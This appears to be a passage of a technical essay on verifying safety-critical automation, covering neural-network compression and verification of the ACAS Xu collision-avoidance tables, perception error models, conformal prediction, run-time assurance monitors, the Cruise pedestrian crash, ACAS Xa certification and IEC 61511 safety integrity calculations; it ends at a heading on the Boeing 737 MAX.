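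Ricky Butler and George Finelli examined possible shortcuts to testing in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). One is to run many copies at once, but even 10,000 copies would need 34 years. Another is to have separate teams write two versions of the software, so that the system fails only if both fail together. If each version fails once in 30,000 hours and the failures are independent, both fail together about once in 900 million hours. But if only 1% of the failures are shared, the combined rate is 300 times higher. Butler and Finelli argue that establishing independence precisely enough would take about as much testing as the shortcut was meant to avoid.

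Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose a tester starts out regarding every failure rate as equally plausible and then sees *t* hours without a failure. The probability that the system will survive another *s* hours is

*t* / (*t* + *s*)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. A tester can justify much more confidence only with strong evidence from elsewhere, such as a proof or experience with similar systems. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that anyone can measure the strength of such evidence well enough to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

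Their argument is weaker for a system that acts only when other protections have failed. If aircraft get onto a collision course once in 20 million hours, collision avoidance can fail in 2% of those cases and still limit collisions to one in a billion hours. Testers can demonstrate a failure rate below 2% with about 150 failure-free trials. Similarly, for a plant trip, about 3,000 failure-free demands would establish a failure probability below 1 in 1,000. In both cases, the trials have to resemble real emergencies, and the layers must not fail for the same reason.

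Supporters of simulation reply more directly that computers can supply the missing hours. EUROCONTROL's 30 billion simulated hours are ten times what the rule requires. But the rule then applies only to the simulated world, and engineers have to show that its traffic, pilots and sensor errors match the real one. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the simulator omits a kind of failure that occurs once in a million hours. That possibility alone gives an expected failure rate of one in 100 million hours, ten times the target, and more simulation would not reduce it.

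The 30 billion hours are also based on about 12 million recorded hours. If crews make some unusual manoeuvre once in 100 million hours, there is an 89% chance that the recordings do not include it. The model can combine recorded behaviour in new ways, but it has no data on behaviour missing from the recordings.

Engineers can check parts of the simulator separately by comparing its sensor errors with those measured in flight, and its simulated pilots' responses with those in radar data. EUROCONTROL had Lincoln Laboratory and a French company, Egis Avia, run samples of its encounters in their own simulators. This could expose programming errors, but not flaws in the encounter model, because all three organisations used encounters from the same model. Stroeve argues that the simulations used for approval should also represent sensors and pilots differently from those used for design. Otherwise,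 the final test will repeat any mistaken assumptions the designers have already tuned the system to.

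## When a neural network judges the threat or chooses the response

In a graded response policy, a neural network can either choose the response, replacing a table like the one in ACAS X, or estimate the threat from camera, radar or lidar data (lidar measures distance with laser pulses). A network that replaces a table has a few numerical inputs, and engineers can check its outputs against the table, but they have no such reference for a network that interprets camera images.

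### Compressing the ACAS Xu table

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, orders turns as well as climbs and descents. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) explains that its tables are hard to fit in the memory of aircraft computers. The optimisation produces hundreds of gigabytes of data. Engineers shrank the table for turns by a factor of about 180, but it still took more than 2 gigabytes, and a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory.

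A network is a formula with many adjustable numbers. Engineers tune those numbers until the formula reproduces the table's entries, then store only the formula. *Reluplex* (2017) describes a prototype in which 45 small networks replaced the 2-gigabyte table and needed less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Its five inputs are the distance to the intruder, the intruder's bearing and heading, and the two aircraft's speeds. It scores five advisories, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. The advisories are no turn, a weak turn left or right (1.5 degrees per second), and a strong turn left or right (3 degrees per second).

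The table fixes what the network should do at the table's own grid points, but between them a network can do something unexpected. Reluplex is a program that checks every input in a region, including those between the points. One of the properties it checked says that if an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not choose "no turn". In full:

| Quantity | Condition |
|---|---|
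| Distance | 1,500 to 1,800 feet |
| Bearing of the intruder | Within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of straight ahead |
| Heading of the intruder relative to one's own | At least 3.10 radians, so almost exactly opposite |
| Own speed | At least 980 feet per second |
| Intruder's speed | At least 960 feet per second |
| Required output | "No turn" does not have the lowest score |

Reluplex searches for a counterexample, an input that meets the first five conditions and breaks the last. Each network has 300 nodes, and each node adds up its weighted inputs, then passes on the total if it is positive and zero if it is not. Knowing which nodes pass on zero would reduce the network to linear equations, but 300 nodes with two cases each have 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Reluplex avoids trying them all by starting with a rough solution and repairing the nodes that violate their rule. It splits a node into its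 two cases only when repeated repairs fail.

It found no counterexample to this property in any of the 42 networks tested, which took just under eight hours in total. In checks of other properties, one network violated a rule about which advisories may follow a weak left turn when the vertical separation is large, and a check on another network timed out.

### From single outputs to whole encounters

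The head-on property is less reassuring than it sounds, because the network's output is sensible in a situation that a good system would never have allowed to develop. At those speeds the aircraft close at 1,940 feet per second or more, so from 1,800 feet apart they come within 500 feet of each other in less than 0.7 seconds, which is too soon for any turn to prevent it.

To show that a system prevents collisions, engineers have to follow the encounter from the start. Each second, one of 45 networks issues an advisory, which changes where the aircraft will be a second later and determines which network runs next. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed this loop under generous assumptions: perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeyed every advisory at once, and an intruder that flew straight.

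They worked backwards from all possible collisions, which they divided into about 1.3 million groups. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and kept only the positions in which the networks would have given the advisory that led there. They repeated this until no earlier positions remained or the aircraft were still out of range of each other. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded the networks' inputs to a grid. If the search found a path to a collision, they replayed it with the original networks and no rounding.

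The search found real collisions within a minute. In one, a slow drone began turning as soon as a fast intruder came into range but could not avoid it. In another, the drone was already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks turned it back. A third encounter lasted 159 seconds, and a few seconds before the end the command switched from weak left to strong right. At that moment the intruder crossed directly behind the drone, where the value of its bearing jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran consider the jump a likely cause.

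Some of these collisions would have been hard to find by random simulation. In 150 million simulated encounters at equal height, the drone never flew faster than 452 feet per second in a collision, but the backward search found one at 882 feet per second.

Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe when the drone flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but even 1,000 feet per second (about 590 knots) is faster than most drones can fly. Their proof checks for collisions only once a second, and two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second can pass through the danger zone between checks. Bak and Tran note that the method could be extended to cover every moment. All these networks were trained to imitate an early prototype, so the collisions are not evidence against the ACAS Xu described in the December 2020 industry standard.

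### Storing the network's mistakes

If the correct table is available during design, engineers can find every grid point where a network's output differs from the table and store those points as exceptions. The network and its stored exceptions together are called a safety net. In flight, the computer first checks whether the current situation is among the exceptions and uses the network only if it isn't.

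Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for two simplified, publicly available systems modelled on ACAS X:

| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2.2 million | 36 million |
| Share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.2 MB | 1.4 MB |
| Memory for the exceptions | 1.5 MB | 221 MB |

Both fit in the memory of current avionics. A less accurate network needs more memory, but the output is still right because the list of exceptions corrects all the network's errors.

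The guarantee covers only the grid points. In flight, the system rounds the measured situation to the nearest grid point, whereas the original table interpolates between points. The system for turns uses 41 bearings around the circle. If they are evenly spaced, rounding can shift an intruder's bearing by up to 4.5 degrees, or almost 800 feet sideways at a distance of 10,000 feet. Christensen and colleagues leave a proof for situations between grid points to later work. An earlier safety net covered whole regions between points, but only for a single pair of aircraft speeds. Christensen and colleagues also warn that the full ACAS Xu has about 10,000 times as many situations in each part as their system for turns, so their memory figures do not apply to it.

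A safety net reproduces the table exactly, including any bad advice in it. Compressing the ACAS X tables this way would therefore preserve the failures that earlier proofs revealed in them.

### Bounding the chance of an unsafe output

All these checks assume that the network's inputs are exact. Suppose the bearing has an error with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and the network wrongly switches from a left turn to a right turn if the reading is more than 3 degrees too high. The chance of the wrong turn is then 6.7%. This calculation is easy because there is only one input and the switching point is known, but with five inputs the boundary between left and right turns is a complicated surface that nobody can write down.

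*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that calculates lower and upper limits on the probability that a network's output is safe. The program cuts the space of inputs into boxes and tries to prove that each box produces only safe outputs or only unsafe ones. If the safe boxes hold 97% of the probability and the unsafe ones 1%, the chance of a safe output lies between 97% and 99%. The program then splits the undecided box with the most probability, and repeats until the total undecided probability is small enough. Placing the cuts near the boundary between safe and unsafe outputs made the program up to ten times faster than it was with simpler ways of splitting. The tests included the ACAS Xu networks.

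The limits are guaranteed only if the errors follow the assumed bell curve, and each limit applies to a single output at one moment. If a 2% chance of a bad output comes from a bearing error that lasts ten seconds, the system may give bad advice for all ten seconds, and the single-output calculation does not account for this.

### Why an image has no specification

Engineers can easily write "intruder straight ahead" as a range of bearings, but it is hard to write "a pedestrian in the road" as a range of pixel values. A high-definition colour image consists of about six million numbers, and the pedestrian in it may be wearing a raincoat, standing behind a parked car or pushing a bicycle. If engineers could define the set of images that contain a pedestrian with a formula, they could use that formula instead of the network.

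Verifiers can still check that small changes to an image leave the network's answer unchanged. This shows that the answer is stable but not that it is correct, because a network that fails to detect a pedestrian may also fail when the image is slightly brighter. Someone still has to look at the image to know whether the answer is right.

Modelling the sensor does not solve the problem. Katz and colleagues note that the radars and cameras used to detect aircraft without transponders can be difficult to model. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) adds that disturbances in the environment make modelling harder, and that exact methods for checking neural networks work only on fairly small ones. Like several other studies, it replaces the network with a table of its measured error rates.

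### Putting the error rates into a model of the whole system

Some cars can drive themselves in slow motorway traffic but need a driver who can take over. *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving* (Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher, 2021) describes a United Nations regulation that requires such a car to bring itself safely to a stop, possibly in a live motorway lane, if its driver does not respond. Under this graded policy, the car first uses alerts to restore the driver's attention and stops only as a last resort.

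In *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components*, Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024) designed a controller for driver alerts. A network uses eye movements, heart rate, sweating and data from the car to classify the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive. The controller can then choose any combination of a light, a sound and a vibration.

The method starts by running the network on test data for which the right answers are known and counting each kind of mistake. Here is an invented example with 1,000 readings:

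| True state | Classified as attentive | Semi-attentive | Inattentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive (800) | 720 | 64 | 16 |
| Semi-attentive (160) | 24 | 120 | 16 |
| Inattentive (40) | 2 | 6 | 32 |

Suppose the car shows a light to drivers classified as semi-attentive and sounds a buzzer for those classified as inattentive. The buzzer sounds for 64 drivers, only 32 of whom are actually inattentive. Sounding it for both groups would reach 38 of the 40 inattentive drivers instead of 32, but would add 190 buzzes.

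The counts do not show what happens next, so the researchers put the error rates into a Markov model, in which the driver's state changes at random from one reading to the next and depends partly on the alerts. Suppose an inattentive driver recovers by the next reading with a probability of 60% after a buzzer, 20% after a light and 5% with no alert. Allowing for the network's mistakes, the probability is

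0.80 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.51

so a lapse lasts about 2.0 readings on average. With a perfect network, it would last 1.7.

A probabilistic model checker can do this calculation for any set of alert rules. Calinescu and colleagues set limits on the total risk and total nuisance over a 45-minute drive, then used a search program to look for the rules with the best trade-offs between the two. When they ran the search as if the network never made mistakes, none of the resulting designs met both limits, and the predicted risk and nuisance differed considerably from what the designs would actually produce.

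The researchers improved the results by also checking each of the network's answers as it arrived. One check asks whether the network is at least 80% confident, after a correction for overconfidence. They give detailed figures for a different application, a robot deciding whether another moving object is on a collision course with it:

| True situation | Correct when the answer passes the check | Correct when it fails |
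|---|---|---|
| On a collision course | 93% | 89% |
| Not on a collision course | 95% | 50% |

The robot can move off after any "clear" answer, or only after one that passes the check. In their scenario, another object is nearby 80% of the time and on a collision course in a quarter of those cases. A hand calculation with their counts gives a collision on about 2.8% of journeys if the robot accepts any "clear" answer, and 1.2% if the answer must pass the check. The stricter rule adds less than two seconds of waiting to the average journey.

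### When the errors persist or the conditions change

The Markov model treats the network's errors as independent, which is probably wrong for a driver wearing sunglasses. In the invented example, if the network's first output about an inattentive driver persists for the whole lapse, the average lapse lasts 3.1 readings instead of 2.0, even though the error rates are the same. The increase comes mostly from the few drivers who never get a buzzer. Engineers need recordings of whole lapses to detect this effect, because separate readings can't show whether an error persists.

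The method also assumes that the test data resemble the conditions of use. The driver data came from a driving simulator, and Calinescu and colleagues warn that a camera system trained in summer may do worse in snow. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) reports a controller whose calculated chance of completing its task without a collision fell from 93.51% to 78.78% after conditions changed and the network's error rates rose. The proposed remedy is to measure the errors again on recent data and recalculate the controller, but that requires a source of correct labels for the recent data.

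### Conformal prediction

A policy often needs a margin for how far off a network's output could be, but an error rate only measures how often the network is wrong. *Conformal prediction* puts a range around each output that contains the true value with a chosen probability. It does not require the errors to follow a bell curve, or any knowledge of how the network works.

Suppose a neural network estimates the distance to pedestrians from camera images. Engineers take 99 pedestrians whose true distances they have measured, calculate the size of each error, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. If the 95th is 1.8 metres, they attach a range of plus or minus 1.8 metres to every new estimate. A pedestrian estimated to be 20 metres away might be as close as 18.2 metres, and a cautious policy acts on the shorter distance.

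The reasoning is short. If the new pedestrian is just like the other 99, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. In 95 of those places it is no larger than the 95th of the original errors. In general, for *n* measured examples and a permitted failure rate α, engineers use the error in position

*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

and the range contains the true value with a probability of at least 1 − α.

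This provides the error limit *e* that a proof about the response rule needs, though the limit holds only 95% of the time. That 95% is also an average. If nine in ten pedestrians appear by day, the range could be right for 99% of them and only 59% of those at night, and the average would still be 95%.

The result depends on the assumption that the new example is "just like the other 99." Statisticians call this *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the examples, old and new together, would not change how probable they are. Fog breaks this assumption. If the errors follow a bell curve and fog doubles their spread, a range set for 95% in clear weather is right only 67% of the time, and the calculation does not reveal the drop.

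Successive images of the same person are not independent examples, so a per-image failure rate does not show whether errors persist. A five-second approach at 20 images a second gives 100 images. A 5% failure rate might mean that the range is wrong in five images of every pedestrian, which a tracker could smooth over, or that it is wrong in all 100 images of one pedestrian in 20 and right in every image of the others.

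Engineers can account for errors that persist during an approach by treating each approach as a single example and recording its largest error. The guarantee then covers whole approaches, but an error range that holds for 99.9% of approaches requires at least 999 recorded approaches. The range may still not hold in fog unless enough of those approaches took place in fog.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

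On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but ran over her before stopping. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

In January 2024, Cruise published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which included a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent found that the car had detected a collision but had misjudged it as an impact on its side. The policy for a side impact was to clear the road by pulling over, but the right response to a frontal collision with a pedestrian was to stay where it was. The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to one of the car's cameras throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them as part of a person.

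The systems at Überlingen and in the Uber crash failed to prevent a collision, but here the harmful choice came after the collision, at a response level that engineers might easily regard as routine cleanup. Pulling over is a sensible default because a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard, but driving on with someone under the car is far worse than blocking a lane unnecessarily. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the car should move only when the chance that someone is there is below 0.1%. A rule that acts on the most likely kind of collision ignores this difference in harm.

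Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars in November 2023 so that the cars would stay stopped after more kinds of collision. Testers could have looked for the fault beforehand by placing a dummy in different positions under and around a stopped car, giving the software both correct and incorrect collision reports, and checking whether the car ever tried to drive away.

### A simple monitor and a simple action

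If engineers cannot verify a network, they can still limit its actions. In *run-time assurance*, the network controls the vehicle while a much simpler program monitors the vehicle's state. If the vehicle nears a situation from which a simple emergency action could no longer save it, the monitor takes over and carries out that action. Engineers then have to verify the monitor, the emergency action and the switch from the network to that action, and can assume that the network might issue any command.

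Suppose a delivery vehicle travels at 10 metres per second. Its emergency brakes slow it by 5 metres per second squared, and the monitor checks the distance ahead every 0.1 seconds. In the worst case, the network accelerates at 3 metres per second squared until the next check. The vehicle then covers 1.0 metres and reaches 10.3 metres per second, from which it needs another 10.6 metres to stop:

10 × 0.1 + ½ × 3 × 0.1² + 10.3² / (2 × 5) = 11.6 metres

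If the monitor brakes whenever an obstacle is within 11.6 metres, the vehicle stops in time whatever the network does. Proving this does not require analysing the network's millions of parameters, but it does assume that the obstacle stays still and that the brakes act immediately.

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in service on the F-16 since 2014, works on the same principle, with a human pilot in place of the network. It repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up at five times the force of gravity, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. When the path is about to touch a safety margin above the ground, Auto GCAS flies the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot. It has saved at least ten pilots, including a student who lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona in 2016.

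Waiting until the last moment keeps nuisance activations low, which matters to pilots who fly close to the ground on purpose, but it leaves little room for error. An aircraft diving at 45 degrees at 800 feet per second loses about 1,400 feet in such a pull-up, and each second of delay adds nearly 570 feet to that loss.

### The monitor's own sensors

The monitor has to know where the obstacle is. If the delivery vehicle's sensor overestimates the distance to the obstacle by 2 metres, the vehicle can hit it at about 4.5 metres per second, even though the monitor has done exactly what its proof requires. If the monitor depends on the same camera network as the controller, one mistake by that network can cause both to fail.

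Auto GCAS largely avoids this problem because the ground does not move. It needs the aircraft's position and a map, and engineers can survey both in advance. However, it cannot avoid a new radio mast or another aircraft. A car's monitor cannot use a map to locate pedestrians, but its task can be simpler than the network's. To brake for something solid in the lane, it needs a lidar distance but does not need to classify the object as a pedestrian, a bicycle or unknown. Uber's software lost time on that classification. The simpler monitor will also brake unnecessarily for steam, spray and blowing rubbish.

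Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for safety arguments for the British defence ministry's research laboratory, divide the monitor into several guards. One checks whether the environment is within the system's intended limits, another the system's health, and another its behaviour. The templates also require engineers to write down and answer *defeaters*, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim. An obvious defeater for a monitor is that the guard and the network share a sensor. Run-time assurance helps most where the monitor can rely on a measurement that is simpler than the network's task and fails for different reasons. Without such a measurement, it mainly moves the perception problem from the network to the monitor.

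### Grading the response to a network that is getting worse

The monitors above watch the vehicle. Another kind watches the network's own error rate and responds in steps as the evidence worsens. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, describe a controller that draws a random sample from the network's recent decisions, obtains the right answers for that sample, and calculates an upper limit on the recent error rate:

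upper limit = error rate in the sample + allowance for the size of the sample

While this limit stays below a chosen threshold, the controller uses only corrections that take little computation, such as adjusting the network's confidence levels. Once the limit exceeds the threshold, a fallback replaces the network in making decisions, and the controller can restore an earlier version of the network or retrain it. Waiting periods prevent the controller from doing either too often.

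The method guarantees, with a chosen probability such as 95%, that the true error rate does not exceed the calculated limit throughout the run. The controller therefore hands over if the network becomes unsafe. Unlike conformal prediction, the method does not assume that conditions stay the same, because each sample comes from the recent period. The sample must be random.

Lamaakal and colleagues tested the controller on medical images of tissue, pictures of everyday objects in changing styles, and artificial data, but not on a vehicle or a machine. The controller had almost no safety violations and used a moderate amount of resources. It did better than systems that only raised an alarm and systems that adapted constantly or retrained on a schedule.

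The number of right answers required is a serious obstacle for physical systems. At 95% confidence, a standard formula for a single check adds about 12 percentage points to the error rate observed in a sample of 100, so two errors give an upper limit of 14%. Reducing that margin to one point takes about 15,000 right answers. Sharper formulas need fewer when errors are rare, but a limit that must hold continuously needs more.

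The limit also applies to an average over a period, so an error rate of 1% in 1,000 recent images could mean ten scattered mistakes or ten consecutive images in which the network missed the same pedestrian. A controller like this could withdraw a car from service as its lens gets dirty over several weeks, but it could not help during a five-second approach to a pedestrian, because the correct answers would not be available until after the car had reached them.

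## How authorities approve a graded response and watch it in service

Aviation authorities approve collision avoidance by prescribing one logic for every manufacturer and testing each product against it. In process plants, engineers calculate how reliable each automatic trip has to be, and the operator has to show that it meets that requirement. Dangerous assumptions have passed both kinds of approval, so service records matter too.

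### The approval chain for ACAS Xa

Approval starts when a committee of regulators, manufacturers, aircraft operators and unions for pilots and controllers agrees a minimum performance standard. Two standards organisations, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, publish it. According to Katz and colleagues, the standard contains the avoidance logic as well as the required performance and the tests. For ACAS X, the logic is code in the programming language Julia. Manufacturers build the equipment but do not decide when it should issue a resolution advisory (RA).

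| Step | What it covers | Position of ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Performance standard | Logic, required performance and tests | Completed in 2018, revised in June 2023 |
| Technical standard order | A manufacturer's unit | US order in force since 28 February 2020, European equivalent created in 2025 |
| Installation approval | The unit in a particular aircraft type | No system in operation by January 2026 |
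| International standard | Acceptance across borders | Adopted on 7 March 2022, applicable from 3 November 2022 |
| Operating rules | Whether an airliner may carry it instead of TCAS II | Allowed in the United States, and in the European Union since March 2025 |
| Procedures and training | What pilots and controllers do during an RA | The same priority for RAs as with TCAS II |

Installation needs its own approval because a unit that passes every bench test can still fail in an aircraft, for example if the fuselage blocks its antenna. The FAA's guidance on this step, *Airworthiness Approval of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Systems (TCAS II)* (2017), was written for the older system.

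The standard itself can contain mistakes. Manufacturers who first tried to implement the 2018 version found problems, and EUROCAE's *ED-256 Ch. 1* (2019) changed some of the requirements and tests to correct them. *ED-256A* (2023) added more changes from early implementations and from work on other versions of ACAS X.

ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* (2022) made ACAS Xa an alternative to TCAS II worldwide, two years after the first formal review of the proposal. The international standard holds both systems to two limits described earlier, the single reversal and the block on RAs near the ground. Lowering the altitude limit would therefore mean amending several documents in turn.

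The amendment also relaxed a surveillance requirement that fewer than one in a million established tracks of aircraft with Mode S transponders be false. The new limit is one in 1,000. Testers would need about three million tracks with no false ones to show with 95% confidence that a system meets the old limit, and about 3,000 for the new one.

### How serious is a missing advisory?

Authorities also ask what would happen if the equipment failed. They grade each failure from "no safety effect" through minor, major and hazardous to catastrophic, and demand stronger evidence for more severe failures.

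The US order for TCAS II listed only one failure, loss of the alerting function. It did not mention failure to issue a resolution advisory (RA) when one was needed. *Collision Avoidance Systems* (Maggard, 2023), an FAA presentation, explains how that changed after a 2006 collision over Brazil. The pilots of an Embraer jet had not noticed that their transponder and TCAS were not operating, so neither aircraft received an advisory before they collided head-on. Everyone on the other aircraft, a Boeing 737, died.

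The FAA's 2017 guidance added a definition of a missing RA as one that comes late or not at all when a threat is present. The order for ACAS Xa classifies missing and incorrect RAs as hazardous and false RAs as major. Software that could cause a missing or incorrect RA without warning the crew must meet Level B, the second strictest of five levels of development rigour.

Because pilots can also look out of the window and controllers keep traffic apart, the FAA accepts a higher probability of failure than it normally would for a hazardous failure. It does not allow applicants to lower the grade to minor, but Maggard reports that applicants and some of the FAA's own certification offices had been grading a silent loss of TCAS II as minor or as having no safety effect.

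### Eight years without a system in service

By September 2023, three and a half years after the US order took effect, no manufacturer had applied for approval under it. According to the NTSB, the main reason was that European rules still required TCAS II, and Boeing and Airbus would not fit a system that could not be used in European airspace. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) removed that obstacle by allowing airliners to carry either TCAS II or ACAS Xa, though it excludes unmanned aircraft. *CS-ETSO Amendment 18* (2025), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), then created the equipment order that Europe had lacked.

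Airlines still have little reason to switch from TCAS II to ACAS Xa. The FAA stopped accepting new TCAS II designs in March 2022, but manufacturers may keep producing existing ones indefinitely. In its January 2026 report, the NTSB found that no ACAS Xa system was in operation.

The International Federation of Airworthiness reports, contrary to the NTSB, that ACAS Xa is already replacing TCAS II as airlines renew their equipment. The NTSB's account is more convincing because it comes from a detailed investigation and fits the manufacturer's forecast, quoted earlier, of service no sooner than 2035 unless Congress intervenes.

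The US Senate passed the ROTOR Act, which would require aircraft to carry ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast, but the bill narrowly failed in the House in February 2026. In April the House passed its own bill, the ALERT Act, by 396 votes to 10, according to CBS News' *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision*. Families of the Washington victims objected that the technology the ALERT Act relied on was not ready for the market.

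The ALERT Act would direct the FAA towards a rule requiring ACAS Xa on aircraft that already have to carry TCAS (AVweb, *House Set To Vote on ALERT Act Next Week*). The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7613* (March 2026) would give the FAA 45 days to form an advisory committee, which would have a year to report. A proposed rule would follow within 18 months and a final rule within another year. If the act became law at the end of 2026 and every step took its full time, the final rule would come in August 2030. Airlines would then have about 16 months to refit their fleets before the deadline of 31 December 2031, which the FAA could extend by up to two years.

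On 17 November 2026, House and Senate leaders agreed in principle to require ADS-B In on civilian aircraft, including airliners. *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (Funk, 2026) reports that Senator Cruz hoped to pass a bill by the end of the year. In early December the provisions for military aircraft were still unsettled, according to AVweb's *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA*. Accounts of the agreement do not mention whether the ACAS Xa timetable survives.

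ADS-B In can show pilots where other aircraft are heading and sound an early alert. In NTSB simulations, it would have given the airliner's crew at Washington 59 seconds' warning (Ryan, *NTSB: Third of FAA DCA Safety Responses 'Unacceptable'*, 2026). But ADS-B In alone doesn't tell pilots to climb or descend. A law that required only this equipment would strengthen the early-alert stage of the graded response and leave the limits on resolution advisories unchanged.

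### An industrial trip from hazard to proof test

Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) prescribe a process for developing and maintaining a chemical reactor's trip. No international committee writes the trip's logic, because every plant is different. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety functions, and its main users are equipment makers. IEC 61511 covers the process industry and sets out how plant owners should specify, build and maintain a trip.

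The work starts with a hazard analysis, in which a team asks what could go wrong in each part of the plant. The team then works out how reliable the trip must be. The standards group the answers into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a trip that has to act less than once a year, the levels are:

| Level | Chance that the trip fails when needed |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% |
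| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% |

A common way to find the level is *layer-of-protection analysis*. Suppose a cooling failure would overpressurise the pressure vessel once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. An operator who hears the alarm fails to stop the rise 1 time in 10, and the relief valve fails 1 time in 100. Without a trip, the vessel would rupture

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year

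The company's target is 5 ruptures in 10 million years, or 0.0000005 a year. The trip may therefore fail with a probability of

0.0000005 / 0.0001 = 0.005, or 0.5%

which falls in SIL 2.

Designers then choose components that meet this figure. A fault in a trip can stay hidden for months, because the trip normally does nothing. Technicians look for such faults with periodic *proof tests*, in which they simulate high pressure and check that the valve closes. If dangerous hidden faults occur at a rate λ and technicians test at intervals of *T*, a fault stays hidden for half an interval on average, so

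chance of failure when needed ≈ λ*T* / 2

Suppose the transmitter develops such faults 0.002 times a year, the logic unit 0.0002 times and the valve 0.006 times, for a total of 0.0082. With a test every year, the trip fails 0.41% of the time, which meets this vessel's target of 0.5%. With a test every two years, it fails 0.82% of the time. That misses the target but is still within SIL 2, so quoting only the level would hide the shortfall.

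A weak test has a similar effect. If the yearly test finds 90% of faults and the rest stay hidden until an overhaul every ten years, the failure probability is

0.9 × 0.0082 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 0.0082 × 10/2 = 0.78%

These calculations cover random hardware faults. A software error or a wrong setpoint has no comparable failure rate, so the standards address these with design and review methods that become stricter at higher levels. IEC 61511 also requires a functional safety assessment before the hazard is present. The assessment team must include at least one senior, competent person from outside the design team, though that person may work for the same company.

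### When the alarm and the trip share a sensor

The calculation multiplies the failure probabilities, so it assumes that the layers fail independently. Suppose a designer saves money by running the alarm and the trip from the same pressure transmitter. If the transmitter reads low, the alarm stays silent and the trip does not act. The usual rule is then to give the operator no credit:

| | Separate transmitters | Shared transmitter |
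|---|---|---|
| Cooling failures a year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Operator fails | 0.1 | No credit |
| Relief valve fails | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Ruptures a year without the trip | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Permitted failure of the trip | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Required level | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |

This rule is deliberately pessimistic, because an operator with a working transmitter can still respond if the trip's valve sticks. In the example, the transmitter is out of action 0.1% of the time and the rest of the trip 0.31% of the time. The chance that the alarm response and the trip both fail is about 0.1% + 0.1 × 0.31%, or 0.13%. The vessel would rupture about 1.3 times in a million years, compared with 4.1 times if the operator's response never worked. But 1.3 is still more than twice the target, and failures of the shared transmitter account for most of it.

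IEC 61511 requires a SIL 3 trip to keep working after one hardware fault, so the trip normally needs duplicated parts. Adding a second transmitter for the alarm is usually much cheaper than duplicating those parts.

Alarms that share a sensor can fail together, as they did before the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London. On 11 December 2005 the level gauge on a petrol tank stuck while the tank was filling. The tank's three level alarms all relied on that gauge, so none sounded. The last safeguard was an independent high-level switch that should have stopped the flow. It was disabled because its test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position, and nobody had fitted one. Petrol overflowed and the vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people.

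British regulators reported in 2011 that the gauge had stuck 14 times in the three and a half months before the explosion. Those events had given the depot's staff evidence that the lower rungs would fail together.

### A common logic or a target for each function

Aviation has good reason to prescribe the logic, because two aircraft from different manufacturers have to choose opposite directions within seconds, and this is much easier to guarantee if both follow the same published rules. Many groups can also examine a common logic, and every airline can learn from the same service records. However, an error in the standard affects the whole fleet, and corrections are slow. Version 7.1 came six years after the Überlingen collision.

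A plant can change a trip in weeks, and engineers can fit it to the hazard. But each calculation depends on local estimates. If cooling failures are twice as frequent as assumed, and the operator and the relief valve each fail twice as often, the vessel will rupture eight times as often as calculated. An assessor may have few records to use in challenging any of the three estimates.

The two approaches overlap, since aviation authorities also set failure probabilities for equipment and IEC 61511 also prescribes some design features. In both fields, the required evidence depends on an early judgement about how severe a failure would be and how people would respond. The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX shows how consequential that judgement can be.

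### The Boeing 737 MAX

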